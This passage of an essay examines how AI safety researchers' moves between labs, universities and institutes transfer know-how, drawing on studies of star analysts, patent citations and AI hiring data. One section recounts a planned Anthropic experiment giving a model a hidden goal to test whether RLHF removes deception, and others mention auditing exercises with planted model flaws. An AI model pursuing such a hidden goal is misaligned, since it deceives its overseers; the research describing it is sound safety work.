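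New institutions are probably the hardest case. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, another study of analysts, found that stars hired to strengthen an existing activity performed worse only in the short term, while those hired to start something new also did worse in the long term. Stars hired to start something new could preserve some of their performance by bringing colleagues. A group that moves together, as several researchers did when they left the start-up Thinking Machines for OpenAI, may therefore keep more of its skill than the same people would if they moved separately. But a safety institute with one vacancy and a government pay scale can't easily hire a group.

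### How far analysts resemble researchers

The main objection is that analysts are not researchers, and the study's measure of performance widens the difference. Money managers scored analysts partly on accessibility and service, and a bank's sales staff kept analysts in contact with those managers. The ranking is also relative. James Cunningham was the top analyst for specialty chemicals from 1983 to 1986 and fell to third when he left F. Eberstadt for First Boston. Groysberg and colleagues count that as a decline, but the third-best evaluator of AI models in the country would still be an excellent hire for an institute.

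The average fall of 20% also leaves most of a star's performance intact. The loss is a problem for a bank that paid a premium based on the star's past results, but a new safety body where nobody has trained a reward model should care more about what the recruit can still do. These studies of analysts mostly tracked the stars' own results, so they can't show whether colleagues learned from the stars, which is what matters if the aim is to spread know-how.

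How well performance carries over to a new employer differs between jobs, even within one profession. *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research on American football which suggests that the nature of a job sometimes determines whether a top performer can repeat the performance elsewhere. Safety jobs vary too. The evidence on analysts may hardly apply to somebody who designs theoretical oversight schemes and needs little more than a whiteboard and good critics, but it applies much better to an engineer who has spent four years working in one company's training system.

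Some of Groysberg's analysts did keep their performance. Anand reports that women, who made up 18% of the sample, showed no significant decline when they moved. Groysberg's explanation is that they had less access to the male social networks inside their firms, so they built stronger relationships with clients, the companies they covered and the press, and could take those relationships with them. Groysberg, Nanda and Prats, in *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?*, also found that new ventures were more likely to survive if a star analyst had founded them. Stars therefore seem to take something valuable with them when they leave a bank, though it could be a famous name that attracts clients.

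The explanation for the women's results creates a tension between the two sceptical views. As the field makes more of its tools and methods public, experienced researchers may become less necessary, but their skills also become more portable because they leave less behind when they change jobs. An evaluator who has used Inspect for years can start work in their first week at another organisation that uses it.

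### Evidence that would separate the two reasons

The two reasons lead to different predictions about a researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a small institute. If safety knowledge is mostly public, the institute's existing staff should be about as good as the newcomer once they have done the reading, given the same equipment. If performance depends on the lab, the newcomer should do noticeably worse than before, but recover if the institute gets better computing power and model access.

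An exercise like Anthropic's could test both predictions. An organiser would plant flaws in a model and ask many teams to find them. Half the teams would include someone who had trained or tested models at a frontier lab, and the other half would have the same papers, code and preparation time but no such person. Within each half, some teams would get the weights, training data and a large computing budget, while others could only query the model. If the veterans made little difference at either level of access, that would favour the argument from publication. If fuller access raised every team's score and veterans without it did no better than novices, that would favour the argument from tools. A large advantage for veterans at both levels would count against both arguments. Anthropic's exercise compared levels of access, but four teams were too few to isolate the effect of experience as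 well.

Measuring the value of colleagues requires another comparison, between people who move alone and people who move in groups, when both join similarly equipped labs. Safety researchers may make too few such moves for reliable statistics, and the groups would not form at random.

A publication delay might be easier to study. If outside researchers learn about a topic mainly from a lab's papers, they should fall behind when the lab holds those papers back for six months. If only the organisations that had recently hired from the lab kept up, their recruits were probably supplying what the papers had supplied.

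## The view that these moves strengthen the leading labs at others' expense

Many critics of the frontier labs agree that researchers bring useful skills when they join, but think the result is bad for three reasons. Safety researchers also help a lab build more powerful models. Their departure leaves universities, non-profits and governments with fewer experts. And if most of the field works for a few companies, it may pursue a narrower range of ideas. These arguments don't depend on one another. For example, a theorist who joins a lab might not speed up its progress but still leave a university department without its only specialist.

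### Safety research that speeds up AI

RLHF is the usual example. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career guide from 80,000 Hours, explains that models are much more useful when they do what people want, and that companies are more likely to adopt and build on useful models. RLHF has helped developers control their models, but it has also arguably sped up the field, leaving less time to deal with the risks. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says that people disagree strongly about which research does.

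Safety work can also give a lab a reason to build bigger models. Karen Hao gives an example in *Empire of AI*, her book about OpenAI. In 2017 a team under Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was using human preferences to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on language, but OpenAI's first GPT model was too weak for a meaningful conversation about human values. He and other safety researchers therefore trained larger models, which led to GPT-2.

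Hao also describes a safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Shortly afterwards, he circulated a memo he had brought with him, which argued for the benefits of scaling up language models. This is a very direct example of capability know-how moving with a safety researcher. But Hao credits GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in 2020 and every other lab could also see, with convincing DeepMind to put more resources into such models.

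Some critics go further and argue that safety researchers at OpenAI did more to start the race to build large language models than to make the models safe. They point out that most of Anthropic's founders co-wrote a 2020 paper on *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. But competitors could read that paper without hiring anyone, so this example is a better argument against publishing capability research than against researchers changing labs.

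How much a recruit speeds up a lab probably depends on what they specialise in. 80,000 Hours thought in 2024 that training larger models on more data did most to bring forward very powerful AI, and that adjusting models after that training did less. By that standard, a pretraining researcher is a riskier recruit than an RLHF specialist. Labs have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which uses many of the RLHF specialist's skills, so the difference in risk is probably smaller now.

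Faster progress may also have benefits. If researchers hold back while the world's stock of computing power keeps growing, progress could later come in a rush and give people less time to adapt. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility, and also that an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by staying ahead of careless ones. Both ideas are controversial, and a researcher who has already accepted a job at a lab has a motive to believe them.

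### Fewer experts outside the labs

Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that universities are losing teachers and students to the labs, which could leave too few outsiders who understand AI well enough to govern it. A professor who leaves also stops training students, so the loss could continue for years. A government office that loses its one experienced evaluator may have to trust a lab's account of its own tests.

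The pool of experts seems to be small. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety among the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, almost a third. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to give their own figures, and Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work.

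The estimate can't show whether the labs' hiring has left other institutions short of safety researchers, because Glass.ai did not count safety researchers elsewhere or ask where the labs' staff had come from. It does suggest that even a few hires could matter, since five recruits who barely change a lab's headcount may have been most of a university group.

People also move out of the labs. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*. Labs are among the best places to learn about AI, so universities and governments that lose junior researchers might later gain much better ones, if enough people come back. Some independent employers may hesitate to hire former lab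 staff, especially those who still have a financial stake in the lab.

This argument applies only to recruits from outside the frontier labs. A safety researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic takes nobody away from a university or a government, though the move may further concentrate safety staff at one company.

### Colleagues who think alike

Concentrating researchers at the leading labs can also affect what they believe. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against working at a lab because colleagues might change a recruit's mind for reasons the recruit would not endorse. 80,000 Hours thought recruits were unlikely to reverse their views completely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks of AI, but it considered the danger worth taking into account.

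Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, has described something like this at the company. On 1 December 2026, about three months after leaving, he published an open letter to his former colleagues. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on the letter, he recalled that while at Anthropic he had described its culture as a kind of hive mind. He had not realised then that its distrust of other developers might be turning its most important partners into enemies. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He also praised Anthropic's research and its efforts to recruit altruistic people.

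Zarkesh's letter is about attitudes to rivals, and a company's researchers could share those attitudes while disagreeing about everything technical. But employers also influence which projects researchers choose. A lab has good reasons to fund work that improves its next model, and weaker reasons to fund a theory that may take ten years or a campaign to halt frontier development. If most safety researchers worked for such companies, less of that other work would probably get done, even if nobody forbade it.

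Moves could also widen the range of ideas. A researcher who changes labs brings assumptions that their new colleagues may not share, and one who leaves a lab for a university brings practical experience. The narrowing happens because people move mostly in one direction and then stay.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith knew these objections well when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it researching the risks of advanced AI. In the post announcing his move, he takes the case against joining a lab seriously and explains the case for it in unusual detail.

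He took the job mainly to help design Claude's character and the written specification of how it should behave. He thought his background suited him to the role and that the work was becoming more important. He also wanted to see how frontier development worked in practice after years of writing about it from a distance, and he expected to learn a great deal even if he did not stay.

Carlsmith saw a strong objection to the job itself. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their specification, in which case a better specification would not help much. He gave this some weight, but he thought even an obedient model could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly written. He also expected many cases to fall between plain obedience and disobedience, where the wording could matter.

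He judged that Anthropic was probably good for the world. He thought it could do useful things that are hard to do from outside the frontier, and that these outweighed its contribution to racing and faster progress. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He was less sure of this judgement than he wanted to be, but he did not think his decision depended on whether the company was good overall, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall.

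Carlsmith largely conceded the objection about concentration of talent. He listed groupthink, reluctance to criticise Anthropic, unhealthy competition for status, too much dependence on one organisation, and the possibility that the same people might be more useful if they were more spread out. He weighed these against the advantage of having many colleagues with a similar focus, and his belief that this particular work was notably better for him to do at Anthropic. Beyond that, he wrote, he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

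He took precautions against some of the other dangers. Anthropic agreed that he would need approval only to write about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He planned to keep in touch with people who held different views, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. These measures reduce the pressure on one well-known writer, but a junior researcher might not be able to negotiate the same terms and would have fewer published opinions to be held to.

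Carlsmith also worried that his move would make people trust the company too much. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira made a harsher version of this criticism. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere, but argued that if a company so concerned about safety builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Carlsmith tried to limit the effect by stating his disagreements in his post. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. People who only hear that another safety researcher has joined Anthropic will not know about these disagreements.

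### Working where the models are trained

Much of the case for joining a lab rests on the claim that safety methods matter only if the companies that train the models use them. A university team may invent a better way to stop a model deceiving people, but it won't protect people who use Claude or ChatGPT until Anthropic or OpenAI adopts it.

Some experiments also need a lab's resources. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a project by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger to test whether RLHF would remove deception from a model. He planned to give a version of Claude an ordinary public goal and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether the usual training removed the hidden goal. An outsider who could only send Claude questions could not have run this experiment, though an academic could have tried it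 on a smaller open model.

Anthropic argues that leading on safety requires building advanced models. Nathan Calvin, a critic, objected to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". His list of objections, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also includes the company's huge spending on AI research and its decision to abandon unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of safety measures the company had taken to its own disadvantage, including very strict filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model. Both lists can be accurate. If safety work requires a leading model, a company has to keep improving its models to do that work, and recruits contribute to both.

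Amodei also defends Anthropic's place at the frontier by arguing that the leader's advances in safety eventually spread to other companies. A policy Anthropic published in 2023, which tied safety measures to its models' abilities, gives this argument some support. 80,000 Hours thinks the policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar ones over the following year. Because the policy was public, it could spread without anyone changing jobs. Zarkesh, however, thinks Amodei's strategy has not worked, because Anthropic has not talked enough with the companies it hopes to influence.

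Even if a safety method has to be used in a lab's training run, the lab doesn't have to hire the person who invented it. Its own staff can adopt the method from a paper, as the earlier evidence on public methods suggests. The case for hiring the inventor is stronger when the know-how is hard for outsiders to write down, or when the method needs months of adjustment inside one company's systems.

Hiring safety researchers also doesn't guarantee that a lab will use their work. Two leading members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, quit in 2024. They said the company emphasised financial gain over reducing the dangers, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not provide it. Mrinank Sharma, who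 led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026. In a farewell letter quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

Jacob Coxon made a broader criticism when he resigned from Anthropic's pretraining team in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that he left because he believed AI labs were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) described employees like him as asking former colleagues whether they wanted to keep contributing their labour. Coxon worked on capabilities, so his resignation is weak evidence of how much a safety researcher can achieve inside a lab. People who resign in protest have also probably had worse experiences than those who stay,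 and those who stay have reasons to be discreet.

### When a move does more harm than good

Whether a particular move is harmful depends on how much it speeds up safety work at the host, how much it speeds up AI capabilities, and how much safety work the source loses. Suppose the move brings the host's safety work forward by $s$ months and more powerful models forward by $c$ months, and sets back safety work at the source by $l$ months. The move is harmful on balance if

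$$w_c\,c + w_l\,l > w_s\,s$$

where each $w$ is the importance of one month of that effect. The weights depend on people's views about AI. Someone who expects powerful models to be catastrophic will make $w_c$ very large and object to almost any move that speeds them up.

The share of the mover's knowledge that is capability know-how affects $c$ but does not determine it. Suppose a recruit knows nine useful safety methods and one useful way to scale up training. If the host would have found each safety method within a month anyway, but needed another year to find the scaling method, the recruit could do more for capabilities than for safety. If the host already knew how to scale up training, the same recruit would contribute almost entirely to safety. 80,000 Hours argues from examples such as RLHF and does not estimate the share for AI researchers. Job titles would be a poor measure of it,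 since many labs use general ones such as "member of technical staff".

What the hiring lab would have done without the recruit is harder to observe. People sometimes argue that it would have hired someone else. 80,000 Hours replies that a job offer is some evidence that the recruit will do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries suggest labs are short of talent. It also considers replaceability "too hard to model" to be an important factor in most decisions. Hao's account of DeepMind shows why a recruit's arrival date reveals little about the hire's effect, since the lab received a memo about scaling from a recruit and then saw a competitor's public demonstration. Singh and Agrawal's study of other industries comes closest to measuring that effect, but it measures how much more a firm used a recruit's inventions, not how many months the hire saved.

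Azoulay and colleagues used citations to measure part of what a place loses when a researcher leaves, but they studied only life scientists. A safety team would keep the researcher's papers and code but lose their future work and any knowledge nobody had recorded, and this loss would be greater for a team of three than for a team of a hundred.

If the source is another frontier lab, it may also build powerful models a little more slowly without the mover, which offsets some of the host's gain in speed. So $c$ should be the net effect on both labs. A university or safety institute that loses a researcher usually has no frontier model to slow down. By this reasoning, a leading lab does the most harm when it recruits a small outside team's only expert, learns a training method it would not soon have found on its own, and then assigns the recruit to making models more powerful.

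## How much an organisation learns from the people it hires

Whether a researcher's move helps or harms depends a great deal on how much the new employer learns from it. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety. The best measurements in other fields come from economists who check whether a company cites a person's earlier patents more often after hiring them. These citations do rise by a large percentage, but much of the increase comes from the recruits citing their own work.

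### Before and after a move

Singh and Agrawal began with patents that single inventors applied for in the United States between 1981 and 1990. They found 3,976 whose inventor moved to another company three to ten years later, and counted how often the new employer cited each patent in each of the twelve years after the application. The counts are tiny because a given company rarely cites a given patent in any one year.

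They matched each of these patents with another from the same year and technology class, whose inventor worked at a different company and did not move. If the hiring company was shifting into the field anyway, it should have started to cite the matched patent more often too.

| Yearly citations per patent by the hiring company | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
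| Matched patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

The simplest estimate, which looks only at the years after the move, overstates the effect. In those years, companies cited their recruits' patents more than six times as often as the matched ones, and the gap was 484% in a regression that adjusts for other differences. But the same companies had already been citing these patents almost three times as often as the matched ones before they hired the inventors, and they would probably have continued to do so if the inventors hadn't moved.

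Singh and Agrawal therefore compared changes instead of levels, much as Azoulay and colleagues did with life scientists. The method is called difference-in-differences:

$$(0.0396 - 0.0140) - (0.0061 - 0.0051) = 0.0246$$

Citations to the recruits' patents rose by 0.0256 a year and citations to the matched patents by 0.0010, which leaves a rise of 0.0246 that a general shift towards the field does not explain. Their preferred estimate comes from a regression of the form

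$$C_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta\,(\text{RECRUIT}_i \times \text{AFTER}_{it}) + \delta\,\text{AFTER}_{it} + \text{age and year effects}$$

where $C_{it}$ is the number of citations patent $i$ receives from the hiring company in year $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is that patent's own usual level. $\text{AFTER}_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 at the move, and $\text{RECRUIT}_i$ is 1 for a recruit's patent and 0 for a matched one. The effect of interest is $\beta$, which came out at 0.0283. Dividing this by the starting rate of 0.0140 gives the headline increase of 202%.

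The raw averages give a different figure, a rise of about 183%. An inventor who moved early contributes few years to the "before" average and many to the "after" one, so the two averages weight patents differently. Patents also attract more citations at some ages than at others. The regression deals with both problems by comparing each patent with itself before and after the move, adjusting for its age, the calendar year and the trend in the matched patents.

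The 202% rise amounts to 0.0283 extra citations per patent a year, or about one every 35 years. A recruit with ten earlier patents would bring the company about one extra citation every three and a half years. These numbers are useful for comparing situations but a poor guide to how much a company gained in total.

The hiring companies' citations had begun to rise slowly in the two years before the move, which suggests that some of the interest came before the hire. To address this, Singh and Agrawal built a stricter sample by also matching patents on earlier citations and on the inventor's record. They could match only 2,543 of the original patents, and the ones they dropped tended to be those the hiring company had already cited most. In this sample the early rise disappeared, and the estimated effect hardly changed, at 0.0296.

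The starting rate in the stricter sample was only 0.0022, so nearly the same absolute increase amounts to more than 1,300%. The absolute increase varies much less between samples than the percentage does. An AI lab that hires a safety researcher therefore won't necessarily triple its use of that person's ideas.

### Who uses the recruit's ideas

In the stricter sample, recruits building on their own earlier work accounted for almost half of the increase in the company's citations of their old patents. People who had shared a patent with a recruit accounted for about a fifth, and colleagues without that connection for about a third.

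Almost half of the increase did not require anyone else to learn anything, so "learning-by-hiring" is a slightly misleading name. Singh and Agrawal quote the economist Herbert Simon, who warned in 1991 that anyone who talks of an organisation "knowing" something should specify which people know it.

The table below can be used to check whether the recruit's part shrinks quickly as colleagues catch up. It shows the extra yearly citations per patent in each two-year period compared with the two years before the move, calculated from Singh and Agrawal's estimates.

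| Years after the move | All extra citations | By the recruit | By the recruit's collaborators | By other colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.0378 | 0.0181 | 0.0032 | 0.0165 |
| 3–4 | 0.0348 | 0.0152 | 0.0078 | 0.0118 |
| 5–6 | 0.0326 | 0.0140 | 0.0122 | 0.0064 |
| 7–8 | 0.0125 | 0.0047 | 0.0024 | 0.0054 |
| 9–10 | 0.0157 | 0.0026 | 0.0045 | 0.0086 |

Recruits accounted for 48% of the increase in the first two years and still accounted for 38% in years seven and eight. Their share is much lower in the last row, but the figure there is unreliable because few patents in the sample had that many years left after the move.

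For the first six years, citations by collaborators rose while citations by other colleagues fell. This is partly because a colleague who files a patent with the recruit counts as a collaborator from then on. We would also expect this pattern if people learn mostly by working with the recruit, as Collins's laser builders learned from people who had built a laser.

When the recruit and several colleagues filed a patent together that cited her earlier work, Singh and Agrawal attributed the citation to the recruit, so colleagues who picked up the technique on that project were not counted separately. The figure of one third is therefore the share that reached people with no recorded joint work with her, and it may well understate how much her colleagues learned.

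A company that relies on a recruit for years is in a weak position if she asks for more money or threatens to leave. Singh and Agrawal still don't advise managers to make recruits share everything, because teaching takes time that the recruit and her colleagues could spend on research. They think a company should intervene only if its employees share less than would be good for the company. A safety institute that expects the labs to hire away its best people within a few years probably has more reason than most employers to give up that research time.

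### What the host already knows

How much an organisation can learn also depends on its absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who developed the idea, argued in 1989 that companies do research partly so that they can understand other people's research.

Hiring may itself improve this ability. Singh and Agrawal found that after a move, the hiring company also cited the matched patents somewhat more often, though the recruit had no part in them. The cautious explanation is that the company was moving into the field and hired the recruit for that reason. A more speculative one, which they suggest for further research, is that the recruit helped her new colleagues understand the whole field.

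*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined the patents of engineers who had moved from American companies to companies in other countries. The new employer was more likely to learn from an engineer if the company was less bound to its own past lines of research, if the engineer's expertise was far from the company's, and if the engineer worked outside its core areas. This is nearly the opposite of what absorptive capacity alone would predict, which is that companies learn most from recruits who know roughly what they already know. Song and colleagues concluded that hiring is more useful for exploring unfamiliar technology than for strengthening what a company already does well.

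The two ideas are compatible if the best recruit knows things that the host doesn't but that somebody there can follow. If that holds for AI, OpenAI would learn less from an Anthropic researcher who joins a team doing nearly identical work than from one who brings a method OpenAI has never tried. A new safety institute might also learn a lot from a frontier lab researcher, because it has few settled habits and the researcher knows a lot that its staff don't. But the companies in this study employed engineers and filed patents, so the result is weak evidence about an institute that starts with hardly any technical staff, where nobody may be able to understand the recruit.

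Recruits who already know people at the hiring company are easier to absorb, and perhaps for that reason they seem to bring less new knowledge. In *How do prior ties affect learning by hiring?*, Tandon, Ertug and Carnabuci (2018) studied 6,399 moves by research scientists in the electronics industry between 1985 and 2000. They counted a prior tie if the recruit had shared a patent with someone who was at the hiring company before the recruit arrived.

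They then listed each recruit's patents from the five years before the move, and the earlier patents those cited, as a rough record of what the recruit knew. They classed this knowledge as shared if the hiring company had already produced or cited it, and as unique to the recruit if not. The more prior ties a recruit had, the less the company drew on the unique knowledge relative to the shared knowledge over the three years after the move. Recruits with more ties also relied more on the company's existing inventions in their own new work, and the company was more likely to be the one that built on what they produced. The evidence partly supported the idea that these recruits' inventions had less influence overall.

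Tandon and colleagues explain this by how newcomers settle in. A recruit who already has friends at the organisation can find out what everyone is working on, and has good reason to talk about what they all understand. A recruit who arrives as a stranger knows less about their colleagues' work and may end up explaining something unfamiliar to them.

This complicates the lesson from Groysberg's analysts that people do better when they move in groups. People who arrive together would not count as prior ties here, since none of them was at the host beforehand, but people who follow a friend a year or two later would. A lab that keeps recruiting from one circle of friends may get colleagues who work well together from the first week but have less and less to teach it. Whether that is bad depends on what the lab needs, since a new evaluation team that has to run tests next month might prefer people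 who already work well together.

### Why a host may not change

An organisation can understand a new method and still carry on as before. Pham, Rios and Workiewicz (2025) explored this in *When do firms learn by hiring?*, using a computer simulation in which employees and the organisation learn from each other. They think researchers have paid too little attention to the knowledge that a recruit's ideas have to replace.

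Their model separates two properties of a company's way of working. External fit is how well it performs in the company's circumstances. Internal fit is how closely its parts reinforce each other. *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge*, an account of the study from Esade, the business school where Pham works, gives the example of a restaurant whose kitchen and waiters work together smoothly but which ignores what its customers want. Such a restaurant has high internal fit and low external fit.

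In the simulation, companies with lower internal fit absorbed new knowledge faster, even when they started out performing equally well. In a tightly connected system, changing one part makes the others work worse for a while, so the organisation tends to return to its old practices. Suppose a recruit at a frontier lab proposes a different way of collecting human preferences. It may require changes to the instructions for the people who compare answers, to the reward model and to the tests used to decide whether a model is ready for release. Staff who reject the new method may have good reason, because adopting it without these changes could make things worse.

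When simulated companies in complicated circumstances hired several experts at once, the experts' advice could conflict, because there may be more than one good method for a job and parts of different methods do not work together. An institute that hires one evaluator each from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could spend its first year arguing about how to run a test. The simulated companies also went through long periods with no visible change, while individual employees slowly gave up old beliefs, and then changed suddenly. A manager who checks after six months and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the hire had failed.

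The simulation shows that resistance can arise from mutual learning alone, without office politics or personal dislike of change. As Esade points out, the model leaves out incentives, organisational structure and power, so it can't show how much of the resistance in real companies arises this way.

How much an organisation learns from new hires seems to depend partly on their authority. *Power to the outsiders* (Hong, 2020) found that hiring skilled non-managers from outside predicted more novel innovations when companies gave such staff more decision-making authority. It concluded that hiring outsiders is not enough unless they also have the authority to act on what they know. A lab can recruit an excellent safety researcher and learn little if somebody else decides which experiments to run or, as reportedly happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, withholds computing power.

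### What the source gets back

The old employer may also learn from a move, though discussion of who gains tends to assume that it only loses. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor companies that had lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms those employees had joined. This may be because former colleagues stay in touch, or because the old employer pays more attention to a company where it now knows somebody.

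The effect was strong between distant companies and weaker between nearby ones. Corredoira and Rosenkopf explain that companies in the same region already have many other ways to hear about each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so one more departure might add little to what each knows about the other. A researcher who leaves a Californian lab for the British safety institute could open a more useful channel, through which the lab might learn how the government tests models.

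A researcher's move may do less harm than it first appears, because the loss of safety work at the organisation they leave may be partly temporary. A small university group that loses its specialist to a lab could hear from them about problems that only show up in very large models. How much it hears would depend on what the lab lets its staff discuss, and the group would still need someone who could use the information. Semiconductor companies could look up what their former employees were doing in public patents, but the group could not look up a lab's internal test results.

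Selection is a problem here too. A company may lose staff to a rival because both are working on the same promising technology, in which case the company would probably have started citing the rival even if nobody had left.

### Following AI workers

Researchers have recently begun to study the movement of AI workers directly, using online career histories that the company Revelio Labs collects. Unlike patent records, these histories can include workers who have not invented anything, but they don't show what someone taught others at the places they worked.

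Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, asked whether companies produce more when they hire AI workers from places that employ a lot of them. They searched about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for job titles and descriptions that mentioned AI skills, and linked the moves to 3,502 companies listed on American stock markets. For each company they calculated

$$\text{AI pool} = \sum_i p_i \times \frac{\text{AI workers}_i}{\text{all workers}_i}$$

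where $p_i$ is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from employer $i$. A company that took half its AI recruits from a firm where 10% of the staff worked on AI, and half from a firm where 2% did, would have an AI pool of 6%.

Wang and colleagues then estimated how sales varied with the AI pool among companies with similar materials, capital and staff. With both quantities in logarithms, the coefficient was about 0.005, which means a company with twice the AI pool of an otherwise similar one would have sales about 0.35% higher. Equivalent estimates for ordinary IT workers are several times larger. Wang and colleagues argue that AI spillovers are two to three times as large as IT spillovers, but only after dividing each estimate by that group's share of the workforce, which was about 0.2% for AI workers and 2% for IT workers.

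They also report that the gains came mainly from hiring people who had worked in organisations that had few layers of management or experimented a lot. These recruits had held broader jobs and got larger pay rises when they moved. This is plausible, since someone who has collected data, trained a model and dealt with its users should be useful in more settings than a narrow specialist.

However, the measure of flatness gives reason to doubt this result. It divides the number of employees by the number of management levels, which can be at most twelve. A company with 60,000 employees and twelve levels scores 5,000, so it counts as far flatter than a start-up with 60 employees and three levels, which scores 20. The result may partly mean that companies do better when they hire from very large employers. That would be a different lesson for anyone choosing between a candidate from Google and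 one from a small non-profit.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps where AI workers went between 2010 and 2022 in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers accounted for 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other workers the figure stayed near 83%, so AI hiring became closer to other hiring in how concentrated it was. The central companies in the AI network also changed more often. In the United States, about 73% of them kept their place from one year to the next, compared with about 90% in the network of other workers.

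Li and colleagues measured how central a company was using PageRank, the method Google devised for ranking web pages. A company ranks highly if it attracts workers from other companies that rank highly. When a company's rank rose by one standard deviation, its market value, including debt, was about 2.3% higher the next year, after adjusting for its assets and its numbers of AI and other staff. The link with earnings was weaker and could be due to chance.

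These results are consistent with companies gaining knowledge from well-connected recruits. They fit at least as well with another explanation that Li and colleagues raise, that a company with good prospects attracts both talented people and investors. In that case, we would expect the link with market value to be stronger than the link with earnings, as it is. Li and colleagues also state that financial results do not directly measure the transfer of knowledge.

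Neither study separates safety work from other AI work, so an engineer who tests models for deception and one who improves ad targeting can both count as AI workers. Both studies also measured gains only at listed companies. This excludes most of the relevant employers, including non-profits, government institutes, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private throughout. Google DeepMind's few safety researchers would be indistinguishable from Alphabet's other AI staff in the data. The studies make it more plausible that AI workers carry something valuable between employers, but they don't show whether hiring one makes a safety team better at its job.

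### What patents and hiring records miss

Patent citations track only knowledge that has been written down, since American law requires a patent to describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. If an engineer teaches her new colleagues to read a model's output before trusting its reward scores, they learn something useful that patent citations won't record.

We can't be sure whether patent citations understate or overstate how much skill a company gains from a new hire. Practical skill could spread through a company without leaving a citation. But reading and citing a newcomer's patent is much easier than learning to do what she does, and patent examiners and lawyers add many citations for reasons unrelated to learning. Singh and Agrawal could also only follow inventors who filed patents both before and after the move. They would miss someone who stopped inventing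 to train younger engineers, though she might spread more know-how than any other recruit.

The other large problem is that companies do not hire at random. Palomeras and Melero studied which of IBM's inventors left for other companies in *Markets for Inventors* (2010). Whether an inventor left depended partly on the quality of their work and on how their knowledge fitted with that of other inventors. So the people who move differ from the people who stay in ways that affect how much a new employer could learn from them.

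Matching and before-and-after comparisons remove part of this difference, but they can't rule out that a company decided to enter a field, hired an expert and began using the expert's old ideas in the same year, and would have used those ideas anyway. This problem affects Wang and colleagues' study more than Singh and Agrawal's, because Wang and colleagues compared different companies within an industry rather than comparing each company with its own past. They tried to address it with two sets of statistical instruments, one of which uses differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete clauses. The results were in the same direction, but the researchers acknowledge that conclusive proof is hard to get from such data.

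Even a perfect estimate of how much companies learn from the people they chose to hire would not apply to everybody else. Singh and Agrawal point out that if companies recruit the inventors whose ideas they value most, the next person on the list will bring less. This matters for a safety institute that loses its first choice to a lab and is deciding whether to hire its fifth.

Better evidence would come from moves that had nothing to do with the new employer's plans. Economists have used factory closures and changes in non-compete law to study such moves. The nearest equivalent in AI safety might be a lab that closes an entire safety team to save money. The researchers would still choose where to go, and other labs would still choose whom to hire, but when they left would not depend on anyone's plans for their research. If several of the organisations they joined then got better at finding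 planted flaws in a model, and similar organisations that had tried and failed to hire them did not improve, that would be much stronger evidence than a count of citations.

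## What moves between AI labs have carried

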